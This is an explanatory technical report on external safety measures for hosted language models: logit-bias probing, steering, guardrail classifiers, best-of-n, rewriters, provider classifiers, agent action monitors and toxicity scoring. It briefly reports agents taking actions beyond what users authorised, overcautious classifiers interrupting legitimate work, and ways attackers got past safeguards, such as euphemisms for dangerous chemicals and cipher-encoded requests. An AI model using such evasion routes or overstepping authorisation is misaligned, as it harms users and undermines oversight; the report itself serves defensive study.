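OpenAI's logit bias goes up to 100. Halving that range twelve times divides it into 4,096 steps of about 0.024, which gives a token's probability to within about 2.5 percent of its value. This takes only twelve calls for one token, but a full next-token distribution over a vocabulary of 200,000 takes 2.4 million. At 100 calls a second, that is nearly seven hours, and the program then has to start again for the next token.

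Cleverer searches reduce the number of API calls, but not by enough. Carlini and colleagues biased many tokens at once, so that each reply showed which one scored highest after the bias. Their best method without logprobs averaged 3.7 calls per token, or about 740,000 calls for a vocabulary of 200,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that simple bisection takes 800,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000, at a precision of a millionth of a logit. That estimate appears to use a base-10 logarithm. Halving a range of 100 down to a millionth takes about 27 calls per token, or 2.7 million in total.

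A caller who has recovered the model's final matrix can rebuild each distribution from a few thousand values, but this still takes too many calls. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put the number of values at about 4,600. At 3.7 calls each, that means about 17,000 calls for every token of the answer, on top of the enormous number needed to recover the matrix this way. Real APIs are also noisy. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's models gave varying probabilities for identical requests, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

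Searching makes more sense when only two or three tokens matter. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a version for questions with two possible answers, A and B. Adding 50 to both tokens' logits keeps the model from choosing any other token without changing which of the two is more likely. To test whether A has more than 20 percent of the two tokens' combined probability, a caller can make B's bias lower than A's by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The model then generates A exactly when A's share is above 20 percent. In 4,000 test queries on four open models, the generated letter always matched the answer computed from the true logits. A developer using the hosted model to judge whether requests break a rule could therefore set a strict or lenient threshold with one call per request, as long as the API accepts logit bias and temperature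 zero.

### One token, or 500 calls

If the API refuses partial answers, steering stops after the first token, even if the API returns a complete list of probabilities. Pasting the unfinished answer into a new user message does not solve this, because the API then returns probabilities for a new reply, which may repeat the text, comment on it or start over.

With prefill the loop works, but it is expensive. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of n tokens, the program sends

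nP + n(n − 1) / 2

input tokens. A 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 500 calls and 624,750 input tokens, compared with one call and 1,000 tokens for an ordinary request. Caching reduces the bill, because providers often charge less for text they have just processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total would be equivalent to about 64,000 uncached tokens. Caching doesn't remove the wait between calls. Each call depends on the token chosen in the one before, so they can't run in parallel, and at 0.3 seconds each they take two and a half minutes.

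A program can make fewer calls by requesting many tokens at once, with probabilities at every position, and finding the first token that steering would change. It keeps everything before that token, substitutes its own choice and asks the model to continue from there. If steering changed tokens as often as proxy-tuning changed Llama 2's first choices, and the program always picked the top token, a 500-token answer would need roughly 70 to 125 calls instead of 500. Geng and colleagues mention related schemes for enforcing grammars and warn that costs can stay high when the constraints are complex. The developer also pays for the generated text that the program discards.

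### Models that split text differently

Formulas such as proxy-tuning add the scores that several models give the same token. If the hosted model treats " unsafe" as one token and the expert splits it into " un" and "safe", there is no matching score to add. Liu and colleagues note that even closed models, including GPT-4, often have public tokenizers. A developer can therefore check for a match, but still has to find or train a pair of small models that share the hosted model's vocabulary.

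*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they mean the same thing whatever the tokenizer.

The conversion adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same byte. Suppose the hosted model gives "safe" a probability of 0.5, "sad" 0.1 and "no" 0.4. The next byte is "s" with probability 0.6 and "n" with probability 0.4. An expert with a different vocabulary might give "s" 0.2, "saf" 0.5 and "n" 0.3, so its probability for the byte "s" is 0.7. If an anti-expert gives the same two bytes 0.35 and 0.65, multiplying the hosted model's probabilities by the ratio of expert to anti-expert, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises the probability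 of "s" from 0.6 to 0.87.

The next byte is harder to predict. After "s", the expert might have finished a one-letter token or be partway through "saf", and the program has to consider both. It can't just tokenize the text so far and request the next token. Hayase and colleagues show why with the prompt "Hello wor". The open model OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because its tokenizer always turned "world" into a single token during training. After "Hello" alone, the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03.

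The work of listing every way to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with the text's length. The ByteSampler method keeps only the splits that the tokenizer could have produced. These differ only in the last few bytes, so the program only has to track a few alternatives. On English text, it predicted the next character correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the simple approach.

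Hayase and colleagues then used two versions of OLMo2 1B, from before and after instruction training, to steer the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer. The steered model scored 76.6 percent on school maths problems, compared with 55.3 for Llama alone and 51.9 for the trained OLMo2. On MMLU it scored 59.5 percent, compared with 27.8 for Llama alone and 35.2 for the trained OLMo2. The researchers didn't test safety.

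These results remove one obstacle to borrowing a small model's training but make the others worse. ByteSampler works only with byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer. It also needs the steered model's full distribution, because a top-20 list gives only a lower bound on each byte's probability. And the model has to continue from several ways of splitting the same text into tokens, which ordinary prefill doesn't allow. For a hosted model, a classifier that reads candidates as plain text is usually a simpler way to solve the vocabulary problem.

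### One logit bias for the whole answer

A different approach works within these limits by using a single, fixed logit bias. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn one number for each token in the vocabulary and add the same numbers to the logits at every step. Each answer then takes one ordinary call, with no partial answers or local model.

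To learn the numbers, they sample many answers from the unmodified model and score each one. When the score is simply right or wrong, the value of a token y is

Z(y) = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / p(y | context)

where N is the number of sampled positions, and the sum covers those where y appeared in an answer that turned out right. Dividing by the token's probability corrects for the fact that common tokens appear often in all answers. The bias is log(α + Z(y)), shifted so that the average over the vocabulary is zero. The small constant α keeps tokens with little evidence from getting extreme values.

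For instance, suppose two tokens each had a probability of 0.1 at the same 100 positions, and each appeared ten times. If eight of the first token's appearances led to right answers and four of the second's did, their values are 0.8 and 0.4. If we ignore α, their biases differ by log 2, which doubles the first token's probability relative to the second's.

The accuracy gains were small. On 5,000 competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. On 45 hard science questions, it rose from 22.2 to 28.9 percent, which is only three more right answers. A second set of biases, trained for brevity, shortened Llama's maths answers from an average of 941 tokens to 864, while ordinary fine-tuning shortened them to 466. The biases did not change the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers.

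A fixed bias can't respond to context, so it matches the ideal correction only if the differences between tokens' corrections are the same in every context. This is roughly true for formatting and for signs that an answer is ending, and Cohen and colleagues found that their biases mostly affected these features. It is much less true for safety. "Yes" is a good answer to "Is it wrong to mock disabled people?" but a bad one to "Are disabled people worth less?" If the ideal corrections to "Yes" are +2 for the first question and −2 for the second, the best compromise is 0, which is the same as no correction.

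Their theory puts a number on this cost. With a score between 0 and 1, the guaranteed improvement over the unmodified model is at least

V × (1 − e^(−1/τ)) − ε × √(T / 8)

Here V is how much the score varies between answers to the same prompt, τ sets how closely the ideal model stays to the original, T is the answer's length in tokens, and ε limits how far the fixed bias can be from the ideal correction in any context. V is at most 0.25 for right-or-wrong scores. For a 500-token answer, the guarantee is therefore useless unless ε is below about 0.03, which is very small for a limit that must hold across the whole vocabulary. The formula gives a worst case, and the method can do better in practice, as the maths results show. Still, the formula suggests that a fixed bias works best for short answers.

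A developer could use the same method but score answers for toxicity instead of accuracy. The learned biases might capture habits of phrasing that a hand-written list of banned words misses. Cohen and colleagues didn't try this, and they experimented only on open models. On a hosted model, a developer would face two further obstacles. First, learning the biases requires the probability of each sampled token, not just the text. Second, the API may not accept enough biases. The accuracy biases covered about 128,000 tokens, and nearly 1,700 of them (1.3 percent) were large by the researchers' own standard, but OpenAI's API accepted biases for at most 300 tokens when Carlini and colleagues studied it in early 2024.

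### Rewriting the draft locally

Sketch-guided decoding, which Geng and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only text from the hosted model. The hosted model first writes a complete draft without constraints. A small model on the developer's machine then reads the request and the draft and writes the final version. Because the developer controls this second model, they can rule out forbidden tokens at every step.

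Geng and colleagues tested this on extracting facts from text. Each fact had to link two entries from a list of 1.5 million Wikidata items through one of 857 permitted relations. GPT-4 alone broke this rule in 45 percent of the facts it extracted from one dataset and 37 percent of those from another. Rewriting its output with Llama 2 7B brought both figures to zero. The F1 score rose from 43.6 to 46.1 on the first dataset and from 45.2 to 52.4 on the second.

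The same paper measures the effect of losing access to the logits by comparing two setups with Llama 2 70B as the main model. The first applies the constraints directly, while the second treats the main model's logits as hidden and uses the 7B model to rewrite its drafts.

| Llama 2 70B, F1 score | First dataset | Second dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| Draft rewritten by the 7B model | 32.5 | 43.6 |
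| Constraints applied directly | 42.3 | 55.8 |

Rewriting achieved about 41 percent of the possible gain on the first dataset and 54 percent on the second.

An answer can meet the constraints and still be false. In an example from the paper, a draft correctly places the Mona Lisa in the "Musée du Louvre", but the permitted list includes that museum only as "Louvre Museum". A program that picks one token at a time accepts "Musée", can't continue with "du Louvre", and can end up with "Musée d'Orsay", a different museum. Keeping several partial answers as candidates reduces such errors. The small model can also omit words when it rewrites a draft. When it rewrote GPT-3.5's drafts of sentences' grammatical structure, the share with missing words rose from 2.3 to 16.2 percent.

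A rule about permitted tokens is too crude for safety, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge when they limit their method to structure and syntax. But a developer could replace the grammar with DExperts or a reward model, since all the local model's probabilities are available. The hosted model would then supply the content, and the local model would supply the final wording. No experiment here tests that combination, and the local model might lose some of the quality that made the hosted one worth paying for.

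### Why hidden reasoning weakens steering

Many hosted models now write hidden reasoning before they answer. A program that steers only the visible text starts after this reasoning has determined much of the answer.

In the earlier jailbreak example, steering multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1,100, enough to raise a 5 percent chance to about 98 percent. If the hidden reasoning has already ended with a plan to comply, the chance of a refusal at the first visible word might be only 1 in 10,000, and the same steering would raise it to only about 10 percent. If the word that begins the refusal isn't on the API's list, the chance of a refusal stays at zero.

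The local models also receive only the request and the visible answer, not the reasoning. If the reasoning ends in a particular plan, an expert has no information about whether a harmless opening word leads towards that plan. The expert therefore calculates its correction as if the reasoning had never taken place.

Calling the API once per token would also make the model reason from scratch each time, unless the provider stored its reasoning and let the next call continue from it. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, a 500-token answer would use a million reasoning tokens. Each visible token would follow a different chain of thought, so one word could come from reasoning that led towards helping and the next from reasoning that led towards refusing.

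Steering the visible text should still work for wording. If a model's plan is to criticise an essay, whether the criticism includes an insult is often settled only when the model writes the sentence. The plan is much harder to change from outside, because once the model is writing the answer, the developer can only reword it, interrupt it or throw it away.

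## What can be done with sampled text alone?

A developer always controls the text sent to a hosted model and decides what to do with the text it returns. Safety measures that need only this control still work on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which offer neither logprobs nor prefill.

### Instructions, and the search for better ones

The simplest measure is to write the rule into the system prompt, which needs no extra call and adds almost no delay. In *Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminders* (2023), Yueqi Xie, Jingwei Yi and colleagues wrapped each user's request in reminders that ChatGPT should answer responsibly, and the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 67.2 to 19.3 percent. Models have changed a great deal since then, and attackers who expect a reminder can write prompts that get past it, so developers shouldn't count on a drop that large today.

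Instructions also have side effects. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 suggests a short policy for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Under this policy, the agent can read files, edit code within the task and run tests without asking, but must get confirmation before purchases, destructive actions or changes to outside systems. Repeating phrases like "ask first" can make the model seek approval for safe actions too. In OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut token use by 41 to 66 percent. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than earlier models, but OpenAI warns that it may stop work early if the files it reads contain unclear or conflicting guidance.

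Prompt optimisation is an automated search for a better system prompt. A program runs several versions of the prompt on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, scores the answers, keeps the best version, asks a model for variations on it, and repeats. The score has to penalise wrong refusals, or the search will end with a prompt that refuses everything. Testing twenty versions on 200 requests takes 4,000 calls per round, but the developer pays for the search only once. In *Robust Prompt Optimization* (2024), Zhou, Li and Wang used gradients from an open model to find a short defensive suffix, then added it to prompts for GPT-4. Only 6 percent of the attacks in their benchmark still succeeded.

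### TIDE, and why text can't carry its changes

Trying out wordings tells a developer which of them works best, but not which way to change it. TIDE, the detoxification method by Saglam and Kalogerias, finds a direction by working on the prompt's embeddings. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The program generates a continuation of the prompt and scores its toxicity.
2. It adds small random numbers to the embeddings, generates another continuation and scores that. It does this 8 or 16 times with different random numbers.
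3. It estimates how toxicity changes with the embeddings, and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. It stops when the toxicity score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

The estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ

where X is the prompt's embeddings, Φ the toxicity of the continuation, Uᵢ the i-th set of random numbers, μ their scale and N the number of trials. Suppose the prompt were a single number and the toxicity score were 0.8. If adding 0.1 lowers the score to 0.7 and subtracting 0.1 raises it to 0.9, both trials give a slope of −1, so the program increases the number.

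The table compares TIDE with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), at the RAD strength that gave the perplexity closest to TIDE's. The first three columns of figures give toxicity probability according to Perspective API, in the same low-temperature test. The last two give average maximum toxicity for the same texts, according to Detoxify.

| Model | Unsteered | RAD | TIDE | RAD, Detoxify | TIDE, Detoxify |
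| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 0.120 | 0.003 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 | 0.202 | 0.003 | 0.237 | 0.091 |

The near-zero rates are partly due to using the same scorer for stopping and evaluation. TIDE stops once Perspective API scores a continuation below 0.5, and toxicity probability counts Perspective API scores of 0.5 or more. By Detoxify's scores, TIDE has almost no advantage on GPT-2 and Llama, though it still has a clear one on Qwen3-4B. TIDE was also slower on Llama, averaging 9.0 seconds per prompt compared with 1.0 for RAD. A few difficult prompts raised TIDE's average, and its median was 3.3 seconds.

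TIDE can't work through a text API because its adjustments to the embeddings are too small to change any token. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted embeddings back to text, they recovered the original prompt every time. If a customer submits that prompt, the provider's software looks up the standard embedding for each token, so the adjustment is lost. The smallest possible change to text is a different token, which may alter the meaning and is too large a step for measuring a slope. A customer can still try different wordings and score the results. Rewording each user's request this way would risk answering a different question, so it makes more sense to search once for a system prompt that works across many requests.

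### Screening with a separate classifier

A guardrail model is a classifier that labels text as acceptable or not. The developer's program uses it to check the user's request before calling the hosted model and to check the answer before showing it. If either check fails, the program shows a fixed refusal.

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that they differed widely in which error they made more often, blocking safe text or missing harm. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly blocked safe text much more often than they missed harm, while LlamaGuard-4 and WildGuard did the opposite. Harm was harder for the guardrails to detect in requests written in a cipher or another encoding.

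The strongest tests come from a provider. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier system, which checked requests and answers separately. Some had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless by itself. The new system reads each part of the answer together with the request. Testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A breach counted as serious if the model answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious breaches of the old system in 695,000 queries and two of the new one in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, although two breaches are too few for a precise estimate.

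The new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run, so the team added a cheaper one that screens all traffic and passes on about 10 percent of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The final system costs less than a fortieth as much as the new classifier alone and flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percent and computing costs by 23.7 percent. Developers can copy the two-stage design, but most of the remaining saving came from probes that read the model's hidden states.

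Even when the refusal rate is very low, most refusals can be mistakes. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier flags five in 10,000, at least four of those five are harmless.

Delay also limits the choice of classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents in production, set a target of under 100 milliseconds per check. One candidate missed the target, with a median delay of 150 milliseconds. Some smaller models rejected about as many hostile requests but blocked far more legitimate ones. Checking complete answers can add a much longer wait, because the program can't show any of the answer until the model has finished writing it. The program can instead check the answer in pieces and cut it off if a later piece fails, but by then the user has already read the beginning.

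### How many bad answers get past a filter?

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are bad, and a filter misses 20 percent of the bad answers and rejects 5 percent of the good ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The filter accepts 20 bad answers and 855 good ones, so 20 of the 875 accepted answers, or 2.3 percent, are bad. In general,

bad share of accepted answers = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

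where b is the share of answers that are bad, m the share of bad answers the filter misses, and f the share of good answers it rejects.

The program could sample new answers to replace the 125 it rejected. If 10 percent of the new answers are bad, as before, then 2.3 percent of those that pass will again be bad, however many times the program repeats this. Resampling reduces refusals but doesn't make the accepted answers safer.

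Redrawing can raise the rate of bad answers when some requests are riskier than others. Suppose one request in nine produces a bad answer 90 percent of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 10 percent, and one pass through the filter still lowers it to 2.3 percent. But a program that redraws until something passes will give a bad answer to 65 percent of the risky requests, or 7.3 percent of all requests. It is safer to redraw once or twice and then refuse.

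Halving the filter's miss rate to 10 percent lowers the bad share to 1.2 percent. Keeping the original filter and adding a second with the same error rates lowers it to 0.5 percent if the two make mistakes independently, but doesn't lower it at all if they miss the same answers. With two guardrail models trained on similar data, the result will probably fall in between.

### Choosing the best of several answers

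In best-of-n sampling, the program draws n answers to the same request, has a judge score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The judge can be a toxicity classifier, a reward model or another language model with a written rubric.

The effect on the model's probabilities has a simple form. Let F(y) be the chance that an ordinary answer scores no higher than answer y. If each single answer is rare and no two tie, best-of-n returns y with a probability of about

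pₙ(y) = p(y) × n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

When a judge picks the best of four sampled answers (n = 4), an answer at the very top of its ranking becomes four times as likely, one in the middle half as likely, and one at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula, which also covers common answers.

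Since F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) × log F(y)), the best-of-n formula has the same form as the reward-weighted formula from emulated fine-tuning, p(y) × exp(r(y) / β), with log F(y) as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. Best-of-n therefore reweights whole answers in a similar way, using the judge's ranking instead of its raw scores. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that, in the limit, best-of-n gets the highest reward for a given departure from the original model.

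Researchers measure that departure by the KL divergence, the average of log(pₙ(y) / p(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. From the formula above, that logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × log F(y). The average of log F(y) for the best of n answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, because the true divergence is lower when the model often repeats the same answer. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases. A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its abilities.

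The table adds two invented cases. In the first, a jailbreak has left only 5 percent of the answers safe. In the second, 1 percent of the answers have a flaw that makes the judge wrongly rank them above all others.

| Answers drawn | Upper bound on divergence | Chance of at least one safe answer after the jailbreak | Chance of returning the overrated flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
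| 4 | 0.64 | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 56.0% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96.2% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 4.55 | almost 100% | 92.4% |

Best-of-n can only choose among answers sampled from the model, so it needs many draws when safe answers are rare. But more draws also make it more likely that the judge will overrate a bad answer and select it, so the judge's errors limit this method as they limit a filter.

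A softer version of best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / λ), instead of always returning the top one. A larger λ makes the choice more even. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) notes that this method approaches reward-weighted sampling with the raw scores as n grows, and that it can limit the exploitation of a flawed judge. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that it beats the plain version only under some conditions.

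*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that when choosing among whole answers, the number of samples needed to come close to the ideal distribution can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Choosing one symbol at a time needs far fewer samples, but it requires a judgement at every step and, on a hosted model, prefill.

The program can sample the answers in parallel, so the delay is roughly the time taken by the slowest answer plus the judging. The bill grows with n. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. If an answer takes 500 tokens plus 2,000 of reasoning, billed at the same rate, one answer costs 12.5 cents and four cost 50 cents. GPT-6 Astra customers also can't raise the temperature to get more varied answers.

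There is little direct evidence on safety. ALIGNBEAM returns the safest of three answers, but it also steers their first few tokens, so its results don't show how much choosing the safest answer contributes.

### Rewriting the answer

A rewriter can save a useful answer that a filter would throw away. In *Aligner* (2024), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on questions, draft answers and improved versions of those drafts. The model first learned to copy drafts and then to correct them, so it would leave good text mostly alone. In use, it receives the question and the hosted model's answer and writes the final version. In before-and-after comparisons across 11 models, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8 percent and helpfulness by 68.9 percent. Rewriting requires a second full generation, and the user normally has to wait for the first to finish.

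Self-critique uses the hosted model for the same job. In three calls, the developer asks the model for a draft, a list of the ways the draft breaks the developer's rules, and a corrected version. The developer doesn't need to train anything, but delay and cost can roughly triple. The model may also make the same misjudgement in its critique as in its draft.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent when it reviewed its own answers without being told which were wrong. Newer models are much better at checking their work, and an insult is easier to spot than a faulty proof, but a developer should still test whether self-critique helps before paying for it.

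A rewriter's mistakes on good answers do more harm than a filter's, which cause only needless refusals. If 10 percent of drafts are bad and a rewriter fixes 80 percent of those but spoils 1 percent of the good ones, 2.9 percent of the final answers are bad. If it spoils 5 percent, 6.5 percent are bad. Running a filter after the rewriter would catch some of these bad answers.

### When the provider's own classifier steps in

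Developers also have to handle checks they didn't build. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 generates an answer. These classifiers can pause the answer for several seconds or block it, and OpenAI warns that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and customers can't reproduce these classifiers.

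What the developer learns depends on the rule and the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", that can arrive partway through a streamed answer. Repeated suspicious requests can lead to a temporary loss of access. If the developer labels each end user with an anonymous identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible; otherwise it may suspend the developer's whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar sequence for GPT-5. The organisation first gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

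Anthropic's API gives more detail. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request to Claude Fable returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". The response usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and gives a short explanation. The developer doesn't get a score or learn which passage caused the block. If the classifier blocks a response partway through, the developer should discard the partial answer but still pays for it. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, in categories where it has measured few false alarms.

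The API can automatically send a blocked request to another Claude model. For about an hour, it may also send later turns of that conversation directly to the second model. An auditor who uses this option must check which model wrote each answer, or they will attribute some answers to the wrong model.

Anthropic hasn't always been this open about its classifiers. In 2025, it returned the refusal code with no explanation. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic limited the quality of some answers about building advanced AI models and didn't tell the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and would make these interventions visible. Hidden interventions are especially harmful to an audit because the auditor can mistake a deliberately weakened answer for evidence of what the model can do.

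### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

An agent acts by writing text, such as a command to delete a file or send an email, which a program then carries out. A developer who controls that program can stop any action with access only to the model's text. The program has to check each command before running it, because it can't always restore a deleted database or recall an email.

Provider monitoring can come too late to prevent an action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for misaligned behaviour. But according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the review runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. For some API requests, the system can only send an alert, and it doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface.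 For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before running it, ask a person about doubtful ones, and block everything if the reviewer is unavailable.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for its coding agent. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, or files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first stage makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to flag an action, and a second stage reasons about any action the first stage flags.

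| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

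A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent also gives an agent a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a long task with 200 checked actions. Claude Code therefore tells the agent why it blocked an action and lets it try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, or ends the task if no user is available.

People are not necessarily better reviewers than a classifier. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users, but real users approve 97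 percent of permission requests.

Checks on agents that control robots can be much more disruptive. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that Llama Guard, an open guardrail model, raised false alarms on 18.4 percent of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plans, but on 2.7 percent when it checked at the earlier perception stage. The agent completed 59.2 percent of safe tasks with the perception-stage check and 61.9 percent without a guardrail. The slowest guardrail in the study, RoboSafe, had a latency ratio of 20.4 on safe tasks.

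## Do lower toxicity scores mean safer text?

Most of the detoxification figures so far come from one automatic scorer, Perspective API. When researchers have asked people to check its scores, the raters have generally agreed that the methods reduce abuse. But very low scores are less informative than they seem, and some methods achieve them partly by making a model worse at handling text by and about minority groups.

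### How Perspective produces a score

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective to help publishers moderate comments. People labelled online comments as toxic or not, and Jigsaw trained a model on the labels. Conversation AI, the research project behind the model, said the first version scored text by how similar it was to comments that people had called toxic.

The model receives a short text without the conversation around it, so a slur can get the same score whether it comes from an attacker or from a member of the targeted group reclaiming it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and lists further weaknesses. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. In one cited comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English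 scored 0.97.

Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias likewise treat the score as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised it on a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real collection.

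Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a score s is an accurate probability on a half-toxic set, and a developer applies it to text of which only a share b is toxic. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same in both places, the chance that a text with score s is toxic is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

When b, the share of texts that are toxic, is 4 percent, a text that scores 0.8 has a 14 percent chance of being toxic. If a detoxification method cuts b to 0.5 percent, a text with the same score has a 2 percent chance. So the more a method reduces toxicity, the larger the share of remaining high scores that are false alarms.

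### The same text, a different score

Jigsaw retrained the model repeatedly, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. *RealToxicityPrompts* had 21,744 toxic prompts under its published scores from 2020, but only 11,676 when rescored in February 2023.

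They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. Results changed for 13 models, which shifted the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though its outputs were the same.

Rescoring the same text lowered the average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method, from 0.332 to 0.236. That drop is about twice the published gap between GeDi (0.363) and DExperts (0.314). UDDIA's developers had compared it with older scores copied from the *DExperts* paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA compared less favorably with its rivals than before, even though its own score had improved.

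Toxicity scores from different years therefore can't show which method is better unless someone has rescored all the text at the same time. Saglam and Kalogerias reran every baseline for this reason.

### What replaces Perspective?

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on these snippets to see how it differs from Perspective, but after the closure they won't be able to get Perspective scores for a new method's output.

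None of the replacements solves all the problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Developers can write their own policies for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things.

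*TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge to avoid depending on an outside service. Results are repeatable only if researchers can keep the exact judge and publish its instructions. A hosted judge can change or disappear, just as Perspective has.

### What human raters found

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed check in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and detoxified it in several ways. One was a filter that any API customer could copy. A separate classifier scored up to four continuations, and the program returned the first clearly safe one, or the least toxic of the four if none was. On non-toxic prompts, this filter lowered the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05. Adding PPLM and heavily filtered training data lowered it to 0.01.

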